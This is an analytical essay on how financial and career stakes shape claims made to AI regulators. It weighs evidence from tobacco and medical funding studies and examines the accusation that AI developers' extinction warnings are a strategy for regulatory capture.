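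Within days, OpenAI wrote to former employees that it would not cancel any vested equity, whether or not they had signed. It also released most of them from the non-disparagement terms, Bloomberg reported in *OpenAI Releases Former Staffers From Non-Disparagement Clauses* (2024). A post on the forum LessWrong, *OpenAI Fallout*, questioned whether everyone had received the letter and suggested that prominent safety researchers had not. It gave no example, but pointed out that anyone still bound by the agreement could not say so. Outsiders therefore cannot tell a former employee who has no complaints from one who is forbidden to make them. A committee can get around this by asking the company for its exit contracts.

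Current employees still have to follow confidentiality rules. Around 1 October 2026, OpenAI fired three researchers, Jasmine Wang, Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni, for allegedly sharing confidential information with an outside AI safety organisation. Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI's safety firings raise awkward questions*, writes that exactly what they shared and with whom is not public, although some of it reportedly concerned the design of OpenAI's infrastructure. Korbak says he had been the company's technical contact for METR's investigation of the Hugging Face attack.

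The researchers then published a letter to OpenAI's leaders arguing that the firings would make safety staff afraid to raise concerns, according to CBS News' *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"* (2026). OpenAI answered that a thorough investigation had found clear violations of its policies. Both sides have an interest in how the case is described, OpenAI as a breach of confidentiality and the researchers as a threat to safety. An outsider can't tell which description is better without knowing what the researchers shared.

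Charlie Bullock, a lawyer at the policy organisation LawAI, said on social media that California law protects employees who report to the government, to law enforcement or within their company. In his view it does not protect those who go to private groups or the press, and it probably shouldn't. An employee with a safety concern is therefore better protected when reporting it to a regulator than to an outside evaluator such as METR, even though the evaluator may be better able to judge whether the concern is serious.

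### Funding effects in tobacco and medicine

In other industries, researchers have measured how strongly money is associated with conclusions. For *Why Review Articles on the Health-Effects of Passive Smoking Reach Different Conclusions*, Barnes and Bero (1998) collected 106 reviews of the evidence on passive smoking published between 1980 and 1995. Two assessors rated the quality of each review without knowing who had written it. An author counted as affiliated with the tobacco industry if they were known to have taken its money or joined activities it sponsored.

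Of the 106 reviews, 39 concluded that passive smoking was not harmful, and authors affiliated with the tobacco industry had written 29 of those. When Barnes and Bero adjusted for each review's quality, topic, year and peer-review status, affiliation was the only factor associated with finding no harm. The odds of that conclusion were 88 times as high for affiliated authors, with a 95% confidence interval of 16 to 477, so the effect was large but its exact size is very uncertain. A reader who judged these reviews only by their quality would have missed the best predictor of their conclusions. But the other ten reviews that found no harm came from authors with no known tie to the industry.

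The effect in medicine is smaller, and the evidence covers far more studies. Cochrane's *Industry sponsorship and research outcome*, a 2017 review by Lundh, Lexchin and colleagues, combined 75 papers comparing industry-sponsored studies of drugs and medical devices with other studies. Sponsored studies were 1.27 times as likely to report that the product worked (95% confidence interval 1.17 to 1.37) and 1.34 times as likely to reach a favourable overall conclusion (1.19 to 1.51). The reviewers rated the quality of the evidence as moderate for results and low for conclusions. They had only four papers on harmful side effects, too few to show a difference either way.

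Neither figure can be applied directly to AI. The tobacco industry was an extreme case because it was defending its main product, and odds ratios look larger than risk ratios when the outcome is common. But testimony probably resembles a review article more than a clinical trial, because a witness, like a reviewer, can choose which studies to mention and how to weigh them, while trial authors have to report on the patients they enrolled. The medical figures could therefore understate a stake's effect on testimony. The two studies also share an author, Lisa Bero, whose tests for a true conflict of interest prioritize money over career and belief.

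Such correlations do not show that anyone was dishonest. A drug company may pay for a large trial only after promising early results, so the drugs in sponsored trials may be better on average. Tobacco companies looking for a reviewer had good reason to approach someone who already doubted that passive smoking was dangerous. Barnes and Bero recorded affiliations and conclusions, but their data don't show which came first.

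The Cochrane review is also evidence against crude fraud. Sponsored studies did about as well as the others on most standard checks for bias, and better on blinding, which means keeping patients or researchers from knowing who received which treatment. Bero wanted such checks to account for who paid for a study, according to the University of Sydney's *Industry funding biases drug study findings* (2017). Sponsors can shape a study in ways the checks miss, such as by choosing its research question.

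In six of the papers, conclusions agreed with results less often in sponsored studies than in other studies (a ratio of 0.83, with an interval of 0.70 to 0.98). This finding is harder to explain innocently. Better drugs can't explain it, because the comparison is between a study's data and its own written conclusions. Motivated reasoning still could, so the finding does not prove intent.

### What businesses tell AI regulators

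The evidence on technology companies is thinner. Bak-Coleman and colleagues argue from examples, mostly about social media, and don't estimate how much industry money changes the findings of AI research. They found individual cases of non-disclosure, but their figures don't show how common it is. Meta's research blog names more than a thousand people who have received its grants or fellowships, and a search found only 472 publications by independent academics that acknowledged Meta's funding. These figures aren't directly comparable because one counts people and the other papers. Some recipients may have published nothing that needed a disclosure, and others may have published several papers.

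In *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation*, Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues (2026) collected the written comments on 40 federal dockets, the public files in which US agencies gather responses to a proposed rule or a request for information. Excluding short comments, duplicates and mass campaigns reduced the set from 13,698 comments to 2,664. The researchers used a language model to extract the sources each comment cited and checked the model's accuracy against comments they had marked by hand.

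The study found that businesses cited fewer sources than any other type of organisation in comments of equal length. Universities cited 2.4 times as many sources as businesses, civil society groups 2.3 times as many and trade associations 1.7 times as many. Universities cited research articles at about eight times the business rate. The study was partly a test of information capture, the idea that companies gain influence by overwhelming regulators with technical material. If that were happening in these comments, businesses should have cited the most.

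Trade associations complicate the comparison because they usually represent companies. They cited legal sources more than three times as often as businesses did. Tran and colleagues suggest that a company gives its own view while its association makes the legal argument. If so, the figures for businesses alone understate how much evidence industry supplies.

The researchers found no reliable difference between types of commenter in how much they cited their own work, though they had also expected businesses to do so more than others, as food companies had in an earlier study of public-health consultations. Thirty-eight organisations, 5% of the total, accounted for 55% of all self-citations. Thirteen were civil society groups, ten were businesses, nine were universities and six were trade associations. Of the research papers that universities cited, 40% were their own, compared with 16% for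 businesses, which contradicts the statement in the paper's discussion that businesses "most often refer to their own research". But preprints, which have not been peer reviewed, made up 64% of businesses' self-cited papers, compared with 39% of universities'.

These counts measure how much a comment documents its claims, but not whether the claims are right or the sources balanced. An advocacy group can cite forty papers that all support one side. Tran and colleagues call civil society groups "honest brokers" because these groups cite many kinds of source, but admit that their data do not record which policies a comment supports. They also left out supplementary attachments, so a company that attached its evidence instead of citing it would appear to have little evidence. "Business" here means any firm that commented, not only AI developers.

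The study could not test whether the comments influenced anyone, partly because many of the dockets have not led to a rule. Findings on other federal rules are mixed. Tran and colleagues cite work by Susan Webb Yackee and others finding that well-resourced commenters, particularly businesses, have disproportionate influence on final rules. But Alexander Love's study of 854 rules found that in about two-thirds of the cases where an agency cited a comment, the agency changed nothing in the binding text. A company that can lobby officials and testify at hearings may also have less need to write a well-documented comment.

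### Does employer predict risk estimates?

A more direct test would be to ask people with different employers how likely they think an AI catastrophe is. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) asked 272 experts such questions between September and November 2025. The survey used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, see a summary of everyone's answers and reasons, and can then revise their own answers.

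The experts considered 24 types of risk, and each rated only those they knew about. They estimated the probability of a catastrophe by 2030, such as more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses. For AI with dangerous capabilities, such as designing weapons, their average estimate was 21.5%, assuming that companies and governments took no new measures against AI risks.

The panel can't show whether developers' employees see the risk differently. It included 102 people from universities but only nine from frontier AI companies, and Saeri and colleagues report the answers only in aggregate. Splitting the answers by employer would not help much. If individual estimates had a standard deviation of 20 percentage points, the average of nine answers would have a margin of error of about 15 points in either direction, so only a very large difference would be detectable. For some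 risks, the number of company employees would be even smaller.

Nine people may also be a poor sample of their colleagues. The researchers warn that those who volunteer for a survey on AI risk may be more worried than other experts. The Delphi method can hide differences between groups, because participants see each other's answers and may then give more similar ones. Any comparison by employer should therefore start with the first-round answers. The Commonwealth Bank of Australia paid for the study and reviewed its design, though Saeri and colleagues state that the bank did not influence the analysis.

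A better study would survey the same people before and after they joined a developer, including those who later left. This could separate selection from motivated reasoning, which a single survey cannot do, however large. It could also compare employees who hold equity with those who don't.

Even then, academics would be an imperfect comparison group. Casper and colleagues cite research by Mohamed Abdalla and Moustafa Abdalla, who found that most of the computer science professors they examined had at some point worked for a large technology company or received money from one. If survey respondents from industry and academia gave similar estimates, shared funding could be part of the reason.

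## The charge that extinction warnings serve regulatory capture

Tobacco and drug companies had reasons to reassure the public, and most of the research on how money shapes conclusions concerns industries like theirs. Critics accuse some AI developers of the opposite. They say these companies frighten lawmakers with talk of human extinction in order to get rules that keep competitors out. Written out in full, the accusation has five steps:

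1. A developer warns that AI could cause a catastrophe.
2. Lawmakers come to favour licences or other costly duties.
3. These duties weigh more on small rivals than on the developer.
4. The developer gains.
5. The developer gave the warning for the sake of that gain.

The charge's last step, a claim about motive, does not follow from the earlier steps, which concern only events and their effects. For example, a chief executive might be convinced that next year's models could help terrorists make a virus, and tell a Senate committee so. Congress then passes a licensing law, two start-ups give up, and her company takes their customers. If she would have given the same warning even had the law threatened to bankrupt her, her company's gain does not explain her testimony. The public record could be exactly the same if she were a cynic.

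An executive can also have the motive and gain nothing from it. She might exaggerate a danger in the hope of a licensing law that never passes, or that ends up hurting her own company most.

### Stigler, Yandle and Carpenter

In 1971 the economist George Stigler set out a theory of regulatory capture, arguing that industries often want regulation and get it. *Law Proofing the Future* (Dickinson, 2026) quotes his conclusion that regulation is generally "acquired by the industry and designed and operated primarily for its benefit". The reason is an imbalance of incentives. A rule that costs 100 million customers one dollar each can be worth $100 million to the company that collects it, so the company will hire lobbyists, while few customers will notice. Dickinson, a law professor who thinks courts can handle most new technology with existing law, expects companies such as Google and Facebook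 to shape the rules meant to constrain them.

In an old example of capture, airlines gained such control over the Civil Aeronautics Board that it approved no new trunk carrier (a major long-distance airline) in 40 years, according to The Alpena News' *Against AI regulatory capture* (2026). But that board already existed, whereas the United States has no agency that licenses AI models, so the worry about AI is mostly about who will write the law. Carney (2026), in *It's not 'regulatory capture' by the AI giants*, prefers not to call this capture, because in his view big business created the rules and doesn't need to capture them. Stigler's word "acquired" covers both control of an existing regulator and influence over new law.

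Bruce Yandle, another economist, explained in 1983 how such rules win public support. His example was the ban on selling alcohol on Sundays, which Baptists supported on moral grounds. Bootleggers, who sold alcohol illegally, liked the ban because it removed their legal competition for a day. The Baptists gave politicians a respectable reason to pass a law that also enriched the bootleggers. The two groups did not need to conspire, and the Baptists could be sincere.

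In Reason's *AI's Cozy Crony Capitalism*, Yandle applied this theory to Altman's 2023 licensing proposal and cast Altman in both roles. He wrote that the moral appeal "may well be altruistic—who can know?" but added that a sheltered market could give OpenAI an advantage, because the company would help set the standards for everyone else. In the original story, different people had the moral and financial motives, so an observer could tell them apart. When one person has both, the theory may still help predict which laws will pass, but an observer cannot use it to tell which motive drove that person.

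The R Street Institute, a US think tank, applies the theory without accusing anyone of bad faith. It accepts that many safety advocates are sincere but argues that their fears give large companies political cover for raising their rivals' costs. Lawmakers must also rely on the industry's expertise when they write rules because AI systems are complex, so a company can suggest legal definitions that shift the burden onto other firms. The institute would rather have private bodies govern AI than the state, so its argument supports a policy it also favours on other grounds.

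The political scientist Daniel Carpenter set a stricter standard of proof in 2013. He thought people diagnosed capture too easily, often just by noticing that a rule suited a company. Under his tests, an investigator must first say what policy would serve the public, in enough detail for others to dispute it, and then show that the actual policy shifted from that towards what the industry wanted, and that the industry deliberately and effectively pushed it there. A rule that matches a firm's wishes does not by itself prove capture, because the public might have wanted the same rule.

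This standard makes the accusation against AI developers hard to prove. Whether a licensing law serves the public depends on how dangerous unlicensed models would be. If the danger is grave, people may reasonably want licences even though these also protect Anthropic's profits, but if it is negligible, the law restricts competition without benefiting the public. A critic therefore has to judge the risk before she can establish capture, and her argument would be circular if she then cited the capture as evidence that the risk is low.

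### The accusers and what they stand to gain

Marc Andreessen made the accusation in a June 2023 essay for a16z, the venture capital firm he co-founded. He called the Baptists "naive ideologues" and the bootleggers "cynical operators", and argued that the bootleggers usually win and get regulatory capture, protection from competition and a cartel. His argument allows campaigners to be sincere, since they need only create the demand for a law, and companies with lobbyists then decide what goes into it. Fortune (2023) reported that he repeated the comparison on a podcast sponsored by his own firm.

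Andreessen's firm, a16z, invests in start-ups, which could suffer under rules that large companies can afford to follow. It has since built what it calls a "policy and political program" around defending them. In his essay, Andreessen also wrote that anyone with a salary or grant "to foster AI panic" is probably a bootlegger. By the same reasoning, an investor who profits when AI companies face few rules is probably a bootlegger for deregulation.

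Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, was another prominent accuser in 2023. He is one of the most cited researchers in the field and is not worried about controlling a superintelligent AI, so he would naturally look for another explanation when company leaders warned about the danger. But Meta was giving away models that anyone could download and modify, which a licensing system might have stopped. LeCun's expertise gives lawmakers a reason to listen to his view of the technology, but much less reason to accept his view of rival executives' motives.

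In 2025 David Sacks, then President Trump's adviser on AI, wrote that Anthropic was running "a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fearmongering", a charge the Washington Examiner quoted approvingly. In August 2026, after leaving the post, he compared a federal AI regulator to the offices that issue American driving licences (Kahn, 2026, *David Sacks says Anthropic’s Dario Amodei wants a ‘DMV for AI.’*). He predicted long queues of models awaiting approval and a handicap against China.

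Sacks's best argument accepts that AI is extremely powerful. He wrote that Amodei thinks it is too powerful to distribute, whereas "we believe it is too powerful to centralize". If AI could overwhelm a country's defences, leaving it to two or three licensed companies would also be dangerous. Sacks has a stake in the policy he defends, because he is a venture investor and helped to run an administration that had promised light regulation.

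Jensen Huang of Nvidia made this accusation twice in 2026. On a podcast in January, he argued that no company should ask governments for more regulation, and called the intentions of those who do "deeply conflicted", as Slashdot quoted him. He said they were chief executives and were obviously "advocating for themselves". In July, according to Axios' *Jensen Huang is AI's anti-doom evangelist* (2026), he called the prediction that AI will end humanity "complete nonsense" and said that some companies hoped for regulations "to their advantage".

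Huang is also a chief executive, so his remark about executives applies to him. Nvidia has a general interest in a fast-growing industry and a narrower dispute with Anthropic, which buys its chips but has campaigned for limits on exporting them. His advice that policymakers consult more than "one or two" chief executives is sound whatever his motives.

Some critics want more regulation. Noah (2026), in *There's a Right Way to Regulate AI*, calls Trump a fool for saying that no regulation is needed, but does not want to leave the solution to Anthropic and OpenAI. A legislator can believe a developer's warning and still reject its draft bill. Noah's magazine, the New Republic, ran several articles critical of Amodei and Altman that year, so any stake he has is probably ideological rather than commercial. His position is easy to overlook because the loudest accusers oppose regulation altogether.

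### From a warning to a licence

For years, most of the technology industry's leaders played down the danger from AI. If warnings of extinction were the industry's way of getting favourable laws, most of them should have been giving such warnings. In 2016 Mark Zuckerberg called fear of an AI takeover "more hysterical" than valid, and in 2018 Jeff Bezos dismissed the idea of an AI overlord as "overhyped". Satya Nadella of Microsoft said in June 2023 that he was "not at all worried" about human-level AI arriving. The executives who warned of extinction were Elon Musk and the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind.

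This disproves the idea of an industry-wide conspiracy, but it does less to clear the few companies that did warn of acting in their own interest. A licensing requirement might help OpenAI and hurt Meta, in which case each would be saying what suits it.

Microsoft's position complicates the charge that extinction warnings serve regulatory capture. Its president, Brad Smith, also backed licensing in 2023, but he appealed to ordinary safety, comparing licensing to requiring people to prove they can drive before they get a driving licence. Meanwhile, the company's chief executive played down the more extreme dangers. Anyone whose real aim is a licensing system may therefore not need to warn of extinction.

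Lawmakers have also been slow to adopt the rules that the warnings were supposedly meant to secure. By autumn 2026 Congress had not created the agency that Altman proposed in May 2023. Several states passed laws with Anthropic's support, but these mainly require developers to disclose their safety procedures and report serious incidents. Reason's *This AI Company Wants Washington To Keep Its Competitors Off the Market* accused Amodei of seeking to reduce competition when he opposed a proposed ten-year ban on state AI regulation. The article reasonably advises scepticism when the head of an established firm asks for rules. But opposing a ban on all state rules leaves open what those rules would be, and whether they favour a particular company depends on their content.

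In May 2026 the New York Times reported that the Trump administration was considering a formal government review of new models before release, a change of direction for Washington. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI received briefings on the plan, and The Algorithmic Bridge's *How Anthropic Courted Trump* infers that officials left out most of the industry. Capture could begin with this kind of early access. But the order Trump signed asked companies only for voluntary testing.

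It is also unclear how much the warnings contributed to the change. In his June 2026 essay *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei attributes it mostly to new evidence, above all the hacking abilities of his company's model Claude Mythos Preview. He has an interest in this explanation because it makes his earlier predictions look right. But officials who see what a model can do may become frightened even if its developer's chief executive hasn't warned them.

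In his essay, Amodei proposes a system much closer to licensing than the state laws are. Outside experts would have to test every model trained with more than a certain amount of computing power. They would test for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control over AI, and AI that speeds up AI research. The government could block the release of any model that failed. Whether this would favour Anthropic depends on who would bear the cost.

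### Who bears the cost of a safety rule

If a testing and reporting duty cost every developer $5 million a year, a company with $10 billion in revenue would pay 0.05% of its revenue. A start-up with $20 million in revenue would pay 25%, a share 500 times as large, which could easily ruin it.

Now suppose that the law exempts companies with less than $500 million in revenue.

| Annual revenue | Cost if everyone pays | Cost with the exemption |
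|---|---|---|
| $20 million | 25% | 0% |
| $600 million | 0.83% | 0.83% |
| $10 billion | 0.05% | 0.05% |

The start-up now pays nothing, so the rule no longer protects the giant from it. The medium-sized company still bears a burden about 17 times as heavy as the giant's, but at less than 1% of revenue, that burden is unlikely to drive it out of business. The exemption also gives a company with $499 million in revenue a reason to stop growing or to split in two, because it will owe $5 million as soon as it earns another $1 million.

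Amodei cites such exemptions in his defence. Replying to Sacks and others in August 2026, he said that Anthropic tries "very hard" to make proposals that slow down the leading companies and give smaller competitors an advantage. He said that many of the regulations it has supported exempt companies with low revenue or low spending on training, or apply only to the most advanced models. Anyone can check these exemptions in the text of the bills. He had made the point before, and Lawfare also notes that he repeatedly stresses the need to spare smaller companies.

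In the Washington Examiner's *Anthropic Armageddon* (2026), Eric Miller, a technology adviser, argues that only rich companies could afford independent testing and that a ten-person start-up could never comply with a complicated rulebook. He leaves out that, under Amodei's proposal, the start-up would need to comply only if it trained a model above the computing threshold. A company that can raise $200 million to train such a model can probably find another $5 million for tests, even if it has no revenue.

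However, an exemption can stop working over time. Ball (2025), in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, notes that a threshold set at today's most advanced models will eventually cover many ordinary ones, including those of small firms that may be unable to comply. If the computing power needed to reach the threshold costs $100 million today and its price halves every two years, it will cost $25 million in four years, and much smaller companies will cross the threshold. Ball would apply the rules to large companies and everything they build, a proposal that the Carnegie Endowment (2025) also published. This would exempt small firms even if computing became very cheap, though it could miss a dangerous model from one of them.

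Exemptions based on size don't help with open models, which anyone can download and change. A rule might require companies to watch for dangerous requests from users. Anthropic can do this because its customers use Claude through its own systems, but the developer of an open model often can't, as Ball notes, because other people run the model on their own computers and can remove its safeguards. The rule would cost Anthropic little and could make a rival's business model illegal.

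Miller sees this as the real purpose of Amodei's proposals, and recalls that Amodei once told senators that open models were "going down a very dangerous path". Amodei says he wants rules that "leave room" for them while dealing with their particular risks. Nobody can supervise or recall an open model after release, which is both the safety problem and the reason a safety rule would hurt open models commercially. A regulator who takes this danger seriously cannot avoid affecting competition, but she can ask whether a less restrictive rule would deal with the same danger.

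Kahn defends regulation by comparing AI to restaurants. San Francisco has more than 3,000 restaurants despite its food safety rules, which large chains find easier to follow. The comparison shows that a rule can favour big companies somewhat and still be worth having. But AI might not stay as competitive as restaurants under regulation, because training a leading model costs far more than opening a restaurant.

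### Whether the developer comes out ahead

Exempting start-ups does not help competitors of Anthropic's size. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, argues that Amodei wants the government to require every company to carry out the tests and audits that Anthropic already does. The law would then add almost nothing to Anthropic's costs, while a rival that did not already run them would need to catch up. Karpf thinks all of Amodei's September proposals for slowing AI development would benefit Anthropic in some way. But the same pattern would appear if a company adopted the tests because it thought them necessary and then wanted others to do the same, and lobbying for tests it had never run would look worse.

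Karpf's criticism of how the tests would work is more persuasive. In September Amodei committed Anthropic to giving outside evaluators, such as METR, the same kind of continuing access as employees. He compared them to the supervisors who sometimes work inside banks. Karpf objects that bank supervisors are there because the government requires it and can impose heavy fines. He also asks who would pay the evaluators. Anthropic advertises entry-level jobs at around $400,000 a year, and an evaluator who earns a fifth as much for similar work will eventually apply for one. If the company's investors pay the evaluators properly, the evaluators depend on the people they are checking.

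This would be capture of the evaluator, and it could happen even if Amodei's warning was sincere. Karpf cites another critic, SE Gyges, who argues that Anthropic could take back any authority METR has over it. METR publicly criticised Anthropic's risk report but could not make the company act on the criticism.

Karpf goes too far when he writes that Amodei wants people to trust the industry to regulate itself. In June, Amodei had asked for the government to have the power to block releases, and suggested that either a public agency or private bodies under government inspection could do the testing. The September commitment was voluntary, but it was in addition to that request.

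Large developers might also gain by cooperating with each other. Competition law generally forbids rivals from agreeing to limit output, and a joint promise to slow AI development could fall under that ban. *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) calls the companies' request for an exemption "a ruse". Such an agreement could protect the leaders' profits by relieving them of the need to outspend each other, without imposing any cost on small firms. It could also be the only way to slow a race that no company dares to leave on its own. Who supervises the agreement therefore matters. If officials sit in on the talks and can see what the companies exchange, the companies will find it harder to turn a safety agreement into one about prices or customers.

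The $5 million example leaves out the cost of delay, which counts against all these possible gains. Suppose the company with $10 billion in revenue expects a new model to bring in $3 billion a year. A two-month delay for a safety review would cost it about $500 million in sales, a hundred times what it pays for the tests. Its largest rivals would have to wait too, but exempt companies could use the time to catch up. A large developer therefore stands to lose more money from a power to block releases than from paperwork requirements.

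A government alarmed by a developer's warnings may impose more restrictions than the developer asked for. In June 2026, the Trump administration temporarily restricted foreign access to Anthropic's Fable 5 model. The Washington Examiner's *How Anthropic’s ‘destroy the world’ doomerism backfired on America* argues that Amodei brought such treatment on himself with his warnings, and reports that the government then applied export controls to OpenAI's models too. The administration had other disputes with Anthropic, so the warnings may not have caused the restriction, but if they did, they harmed the company.

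When extinction warnings lead to rules that hurt a company, warning looks like a less attractive strategy from the start, though the company may still have hoped for favourable rules. Suppose an executive thinks a warning has a 20% chance of producing a law worth $1 billion to her company and a 30% chance of producing restrictions that cost it $2 billion. On average, she should expect the company to lose $400 million if she speaks. Nobody knows the real figures, and people who make the accusation usually assume that speaking is profitable.

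### Whether the gain explains the warning

Some of the warnings predate the companies that supposedly profit from them. In 2023, Blumenthal read out a statement about superhuman machine intelligence that Altman had written in February 2015, many months before he co-founded OpenAI, when he had no market share to protect. Schneier and Sanders (2026) severely criticize both companies in *If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them*, yet they agree that people who feared unrestrained corporate AI founded OpenAI and then Anthropic. In their account, the market changed the companies later.

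An early warning is good evidence of where a belief came from, but weaker evidence of why someone repeats it to a Senate committee eight years later. A person can also be both ambitious and afraid from the start. In June 2015 Altman said that AI would probably destroy the world, but that people would build some great companies first.

Altman's later record fits the capture theory badly. A company gains more from barriers to entry when it has a lead to protect, so his warnings should have become louder as OpenAI grew. Instead, he came to oppose the mandatory approval he had once proposed. A cynic could reply that Altman used fear to attract money and staff while OpenAI was small, then dropped it when regulation became a real threat. The cynic may be right, but if louder and quieter warnings are each taken as proof of some commercial motive, nothing Altman did could count as evidence against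 the accusation.

Academics with no developer to protect have given the same warnings. Fortune (2026) recalls that in 2023 Yoshua Bengio called control of AI by a few companies, the result that capture would bring, the "number two problem" behind the danger to human existence. People can evidently believe in the danger without a financial stake in a developer, so an executive's warning need not have a financial explanation. But Yandle's theory would also predict advocates like Bengio, because a bootlegger needs sincere Baptists. A senator therefore cannot infer from Bengio's sincerity that an executive is sincere.

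Several critics no longer defend the claim about motive. Karpf thinks Amodei's concern is genuine but "takes a back seat to his commercial ambitions", because he is not worried enough to delay selling Anthropic's shares to the public. The New Republic allows that Amodei may believe his "scary stories", and compares the developers' proposals with oil companies' climate promises, which most of the companies later abandoned. It adds that oil executives, unlike Amodei and Altman, did not announce that their products could end the world.

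Critics can make the accusation stronger by leaving out motive and arguing that a developer will tend to choose the response that burdens it least, even to a danger it believes in. Karpf expects Amodei to revise his proposals whenever they get in Anthropic's way. Lawmakers can't verify what Amodei privately thinks, but they can compare that prediction with what the company later supports.

### Warnings as advertising, and as distraction

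One variant of the accusation is that developers issue warnings to attract customers and investors rather than to get laws passed. On this view, a model that could take over the internet must be very good, so the warning also advertises the model. Trent (2026), in *Pace the Frontier, Own the Referee*, writes that Anthropic already has a marketing department: "It is called 'existential risk.'" He finds the timing of Amodei's September essay suspicious. Days earlier, Jacob Coxon, an Anthropic researcher, had resigned and said that people building these systems "earnestly believe" they could kill everyone by the end of the decade.

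The timing fits a frightened workforce at least as well as it fits an advertising campaign, and a company that advertised through a public resignation would lose an employee. Anthropic's annualized revenue reportedly rose from $47 billion in May 2026 to $65 billion in August, which the reports attributed partly to demand for its coding tools. Meanwhile, the investor Gavin Baker complained that Amodei's warnings were turning the public against AI and making business harder for the whole industry. Trent and Baker could both be right if the warnings impress business customers and alarm voters. Showing that the warnings increase sales or fundraising would require comparing companies that give them with similar companies that don't.

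The other variant is that the warnings distract from harms AI is already causing, or from practical regulation. Aronoff (2026), in *Sam Altman's Personal Feelings About AI Are a Huge Distraction*, argues that technology executives benefit when the public discusses their opinions and moral character instead of rules for their companies. A hearing lasts only a few hours, so time spent on Altman's fears leaves less for what OpenAI should be required to do. But extinction warnings can also draw attention to AI in general, including its other problems. Amodei's June essay covers job losses, tax and civil liberties as well as catastrophes, though it is only one executive's essay and he chose its subjects. Leach argues that three ideas drew the Senate's attention away from present harms in the 2023 and 2024 hearings, and extinction is not one of them.

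## Stakes that favour reassurance

A company can usually profit from reassurance if lawmakers do nothing, whereas profiting from alarm requires them to pass the right law. Suppose an AI product earns a company $2 billion a year, and a proposed safety rule would reduce that by $200 million. If spending $10 million on lobbyists and friendly studies makes a one-year delay 20 percentage points more likely, the company can expect to gain $40 million from it. The spending pays even if the company expects the rule to pass eventually, and even if its executives privately consider it a good rule.

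### From doubt to delay

A company usually begins by criticising the research on its product, which it can do without saying anything false because every study has gaps. It then argues that governments should wait for better studies. If a local legislature refuses to wait, the company can ask the national government to forbid local rules. It keeps selling in the meantime, so by the time better evidence arrives, millions of people may depend on the product, which makes it harder to restrict.

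Parts of this sequence have occurred in American AI policy. In 2024 California's legislature passed SB 1047, which would have required the largest AI companies to document and review a narrow class of advanced models. The AI Now Institute's *Recasting Regulation as a Barrier to Innovation* says large parts of the technology industry fought the bill "with all their might". Casper and colleagues quote a letter to Governor Gavin Newsom from Zoe Lofgren and other Californian members of Congress, who saw "little scientific evidence" that advanced models would cause mass casualties. Newsom vetoed the bill and called for an approach based on "empirical evidence and science". Lofgren and Newsom were not selling AI models, and the quotations don't show whether companies persuaded them or they reached this view themselves.

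In May 2025 Republicans in Congress tried to bar states from regulating AI for ten years. The NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Why the Trump Administration’s Latest Approach to AI Deregulation is Dangerous* (2025) recounts that the attempt failed after Republican senator Marsha Blackburn withdrew her support. Blackburn objected that Congress had not yet passed national protections to replace the state laws. Banning state rules without a national rule in place leaves AI unregulated for longer, though companies have a fair complaint when every state's rules are different. The pressure continued in 2026, when Trump officials were pushing Republican lawmakers in Nebraska and Tennessee to weaken or abandon AI safety and transparency bills, according to an Axios report cited in Platformer's *The Trump administration's AI doomer moment*.

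A company that demands more evidence of risk may itself be the reason there is so little. According to standard legal advice to businesses, quoted by Casper and colleagues, an engineer who emails a supervisor about a possible design flaw may be creating evidence for a future lawsuit. A company that follows this advice can truthfully tell a committee that its files contain little sign of danger.

### Who gains from calm

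Chip makers lose money from almost anything that slows data-centre construction, whichever developer it affects, so Jensen Huang's Nvidia has a more consistent interest in reassuring policymakers than any developer does. Cloud companies, which rent out computing power, are in a similar position. But a financial stake does not determine what someone says. At the Senate hearing of May 2025, executives from two cloud companies, Microsoft and CoreWeave, accepted federal technical standards more readily than Altman did.

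Investors in start-ups want rules that a young company can survive. Martin Casado, a partner at a16z, has argued that governments should keep to existing law until they understand AI's "marginal risks", meaning the risks it adds to those of other computer systems. This approach sensibly avoids blaming AI for things people could already do with a search engine. It also suits investors, because nobody can measure the marginal risk of a model that doesn't exist yet, so new rules for future models would have to wait.

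Some reassuring claims are easier to check. Transformer's *The “ethics vs safety” fight misses the real enemy* accuses Casado's colleague Marc Andreessen of paying lobbyists to spread the claim that researchers have "resolved" interpretability, the problem of working out what happens inside a model. The newsletter is openly hostile to large technology companies, but a legislator can test its view that the claim is false by asking a few specialists.

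Companies that publish open models have a particular reason to call them safe, since they can't recall a model once it is published. In *Anti-Regulatory AI*, Yew and Judge (2025) write that the AI Alliance, whose members include Meta, IBM and Oracle, opposed SB 1047 and asked for exceptions for open models throughout the bill. In 2021 Google asked the European Union to leave open-source software out of its AI Act. The final law exempts open-source systems unless they fall into certain categories, such as high-risk uses.

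Developers who warn lawmakers about future models also have to reassure customers about present ones. In 2023, Anthropic announced a policy of adding safeguards as its models became more dangerous, and promised that the policy would "not alter current uses of Claude or disrupt availability of our products". That year Amodei warned the Senate about biological attacks. Both statements could be true, but customers and senators each hear only part of the company's view, and a committee can reasonably ask for both parts.

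### The comparison with tobacco and oil

Casper and colleagues print three unlabelled quotations in which the speaker or writer says that the evidence is too weak to justify acting. The quotations come from a cancer doctor who testified to Congress about smoking in 1965, a 1990 paper by Fred Singer against action on climate change, and Lofgren's letter about SB 1047. Casper and colleagues also quote S. J. Green, a former head of research at British American Tobacco who had helped run the company's campaign of doubt. After leaving, he called the demand for scientific proof "a formula for inaction and delay" and usually the first reaction of the guilty.

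Green knew the method from the inside, but honest sceptics also ask for proof, so the quality of the evidence a speaker offers may be more informative. Tran and colleagues cite a study by Natalie Hemmerich and others of public comments on US tobacco rules, in which opponents relied more than supporters on sources that lacked peer review or had conflicts of interest. Tran and colleagues think something similar is happening in AI, because businesses call for evidence-based policy but cite the least evidence of any type of organisation in their comments. That would be a serious inconsistency if the same companies did both, but Tran and colleagues didn't check whether they did.

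The comparison with tobacco is weakest for the largest AI risks, because an AI catastrophe has not happened, whereas by 1965 researchers could count decades of lung cancer deaths among smokers. Tobacco and oil companies also hid what their own scientists had found, as internal documents later proved. No comparable documents show that Nvidia or a16z privately believes in the dangers it dismisses in public, and several developers that do believe in them say so to Congress.

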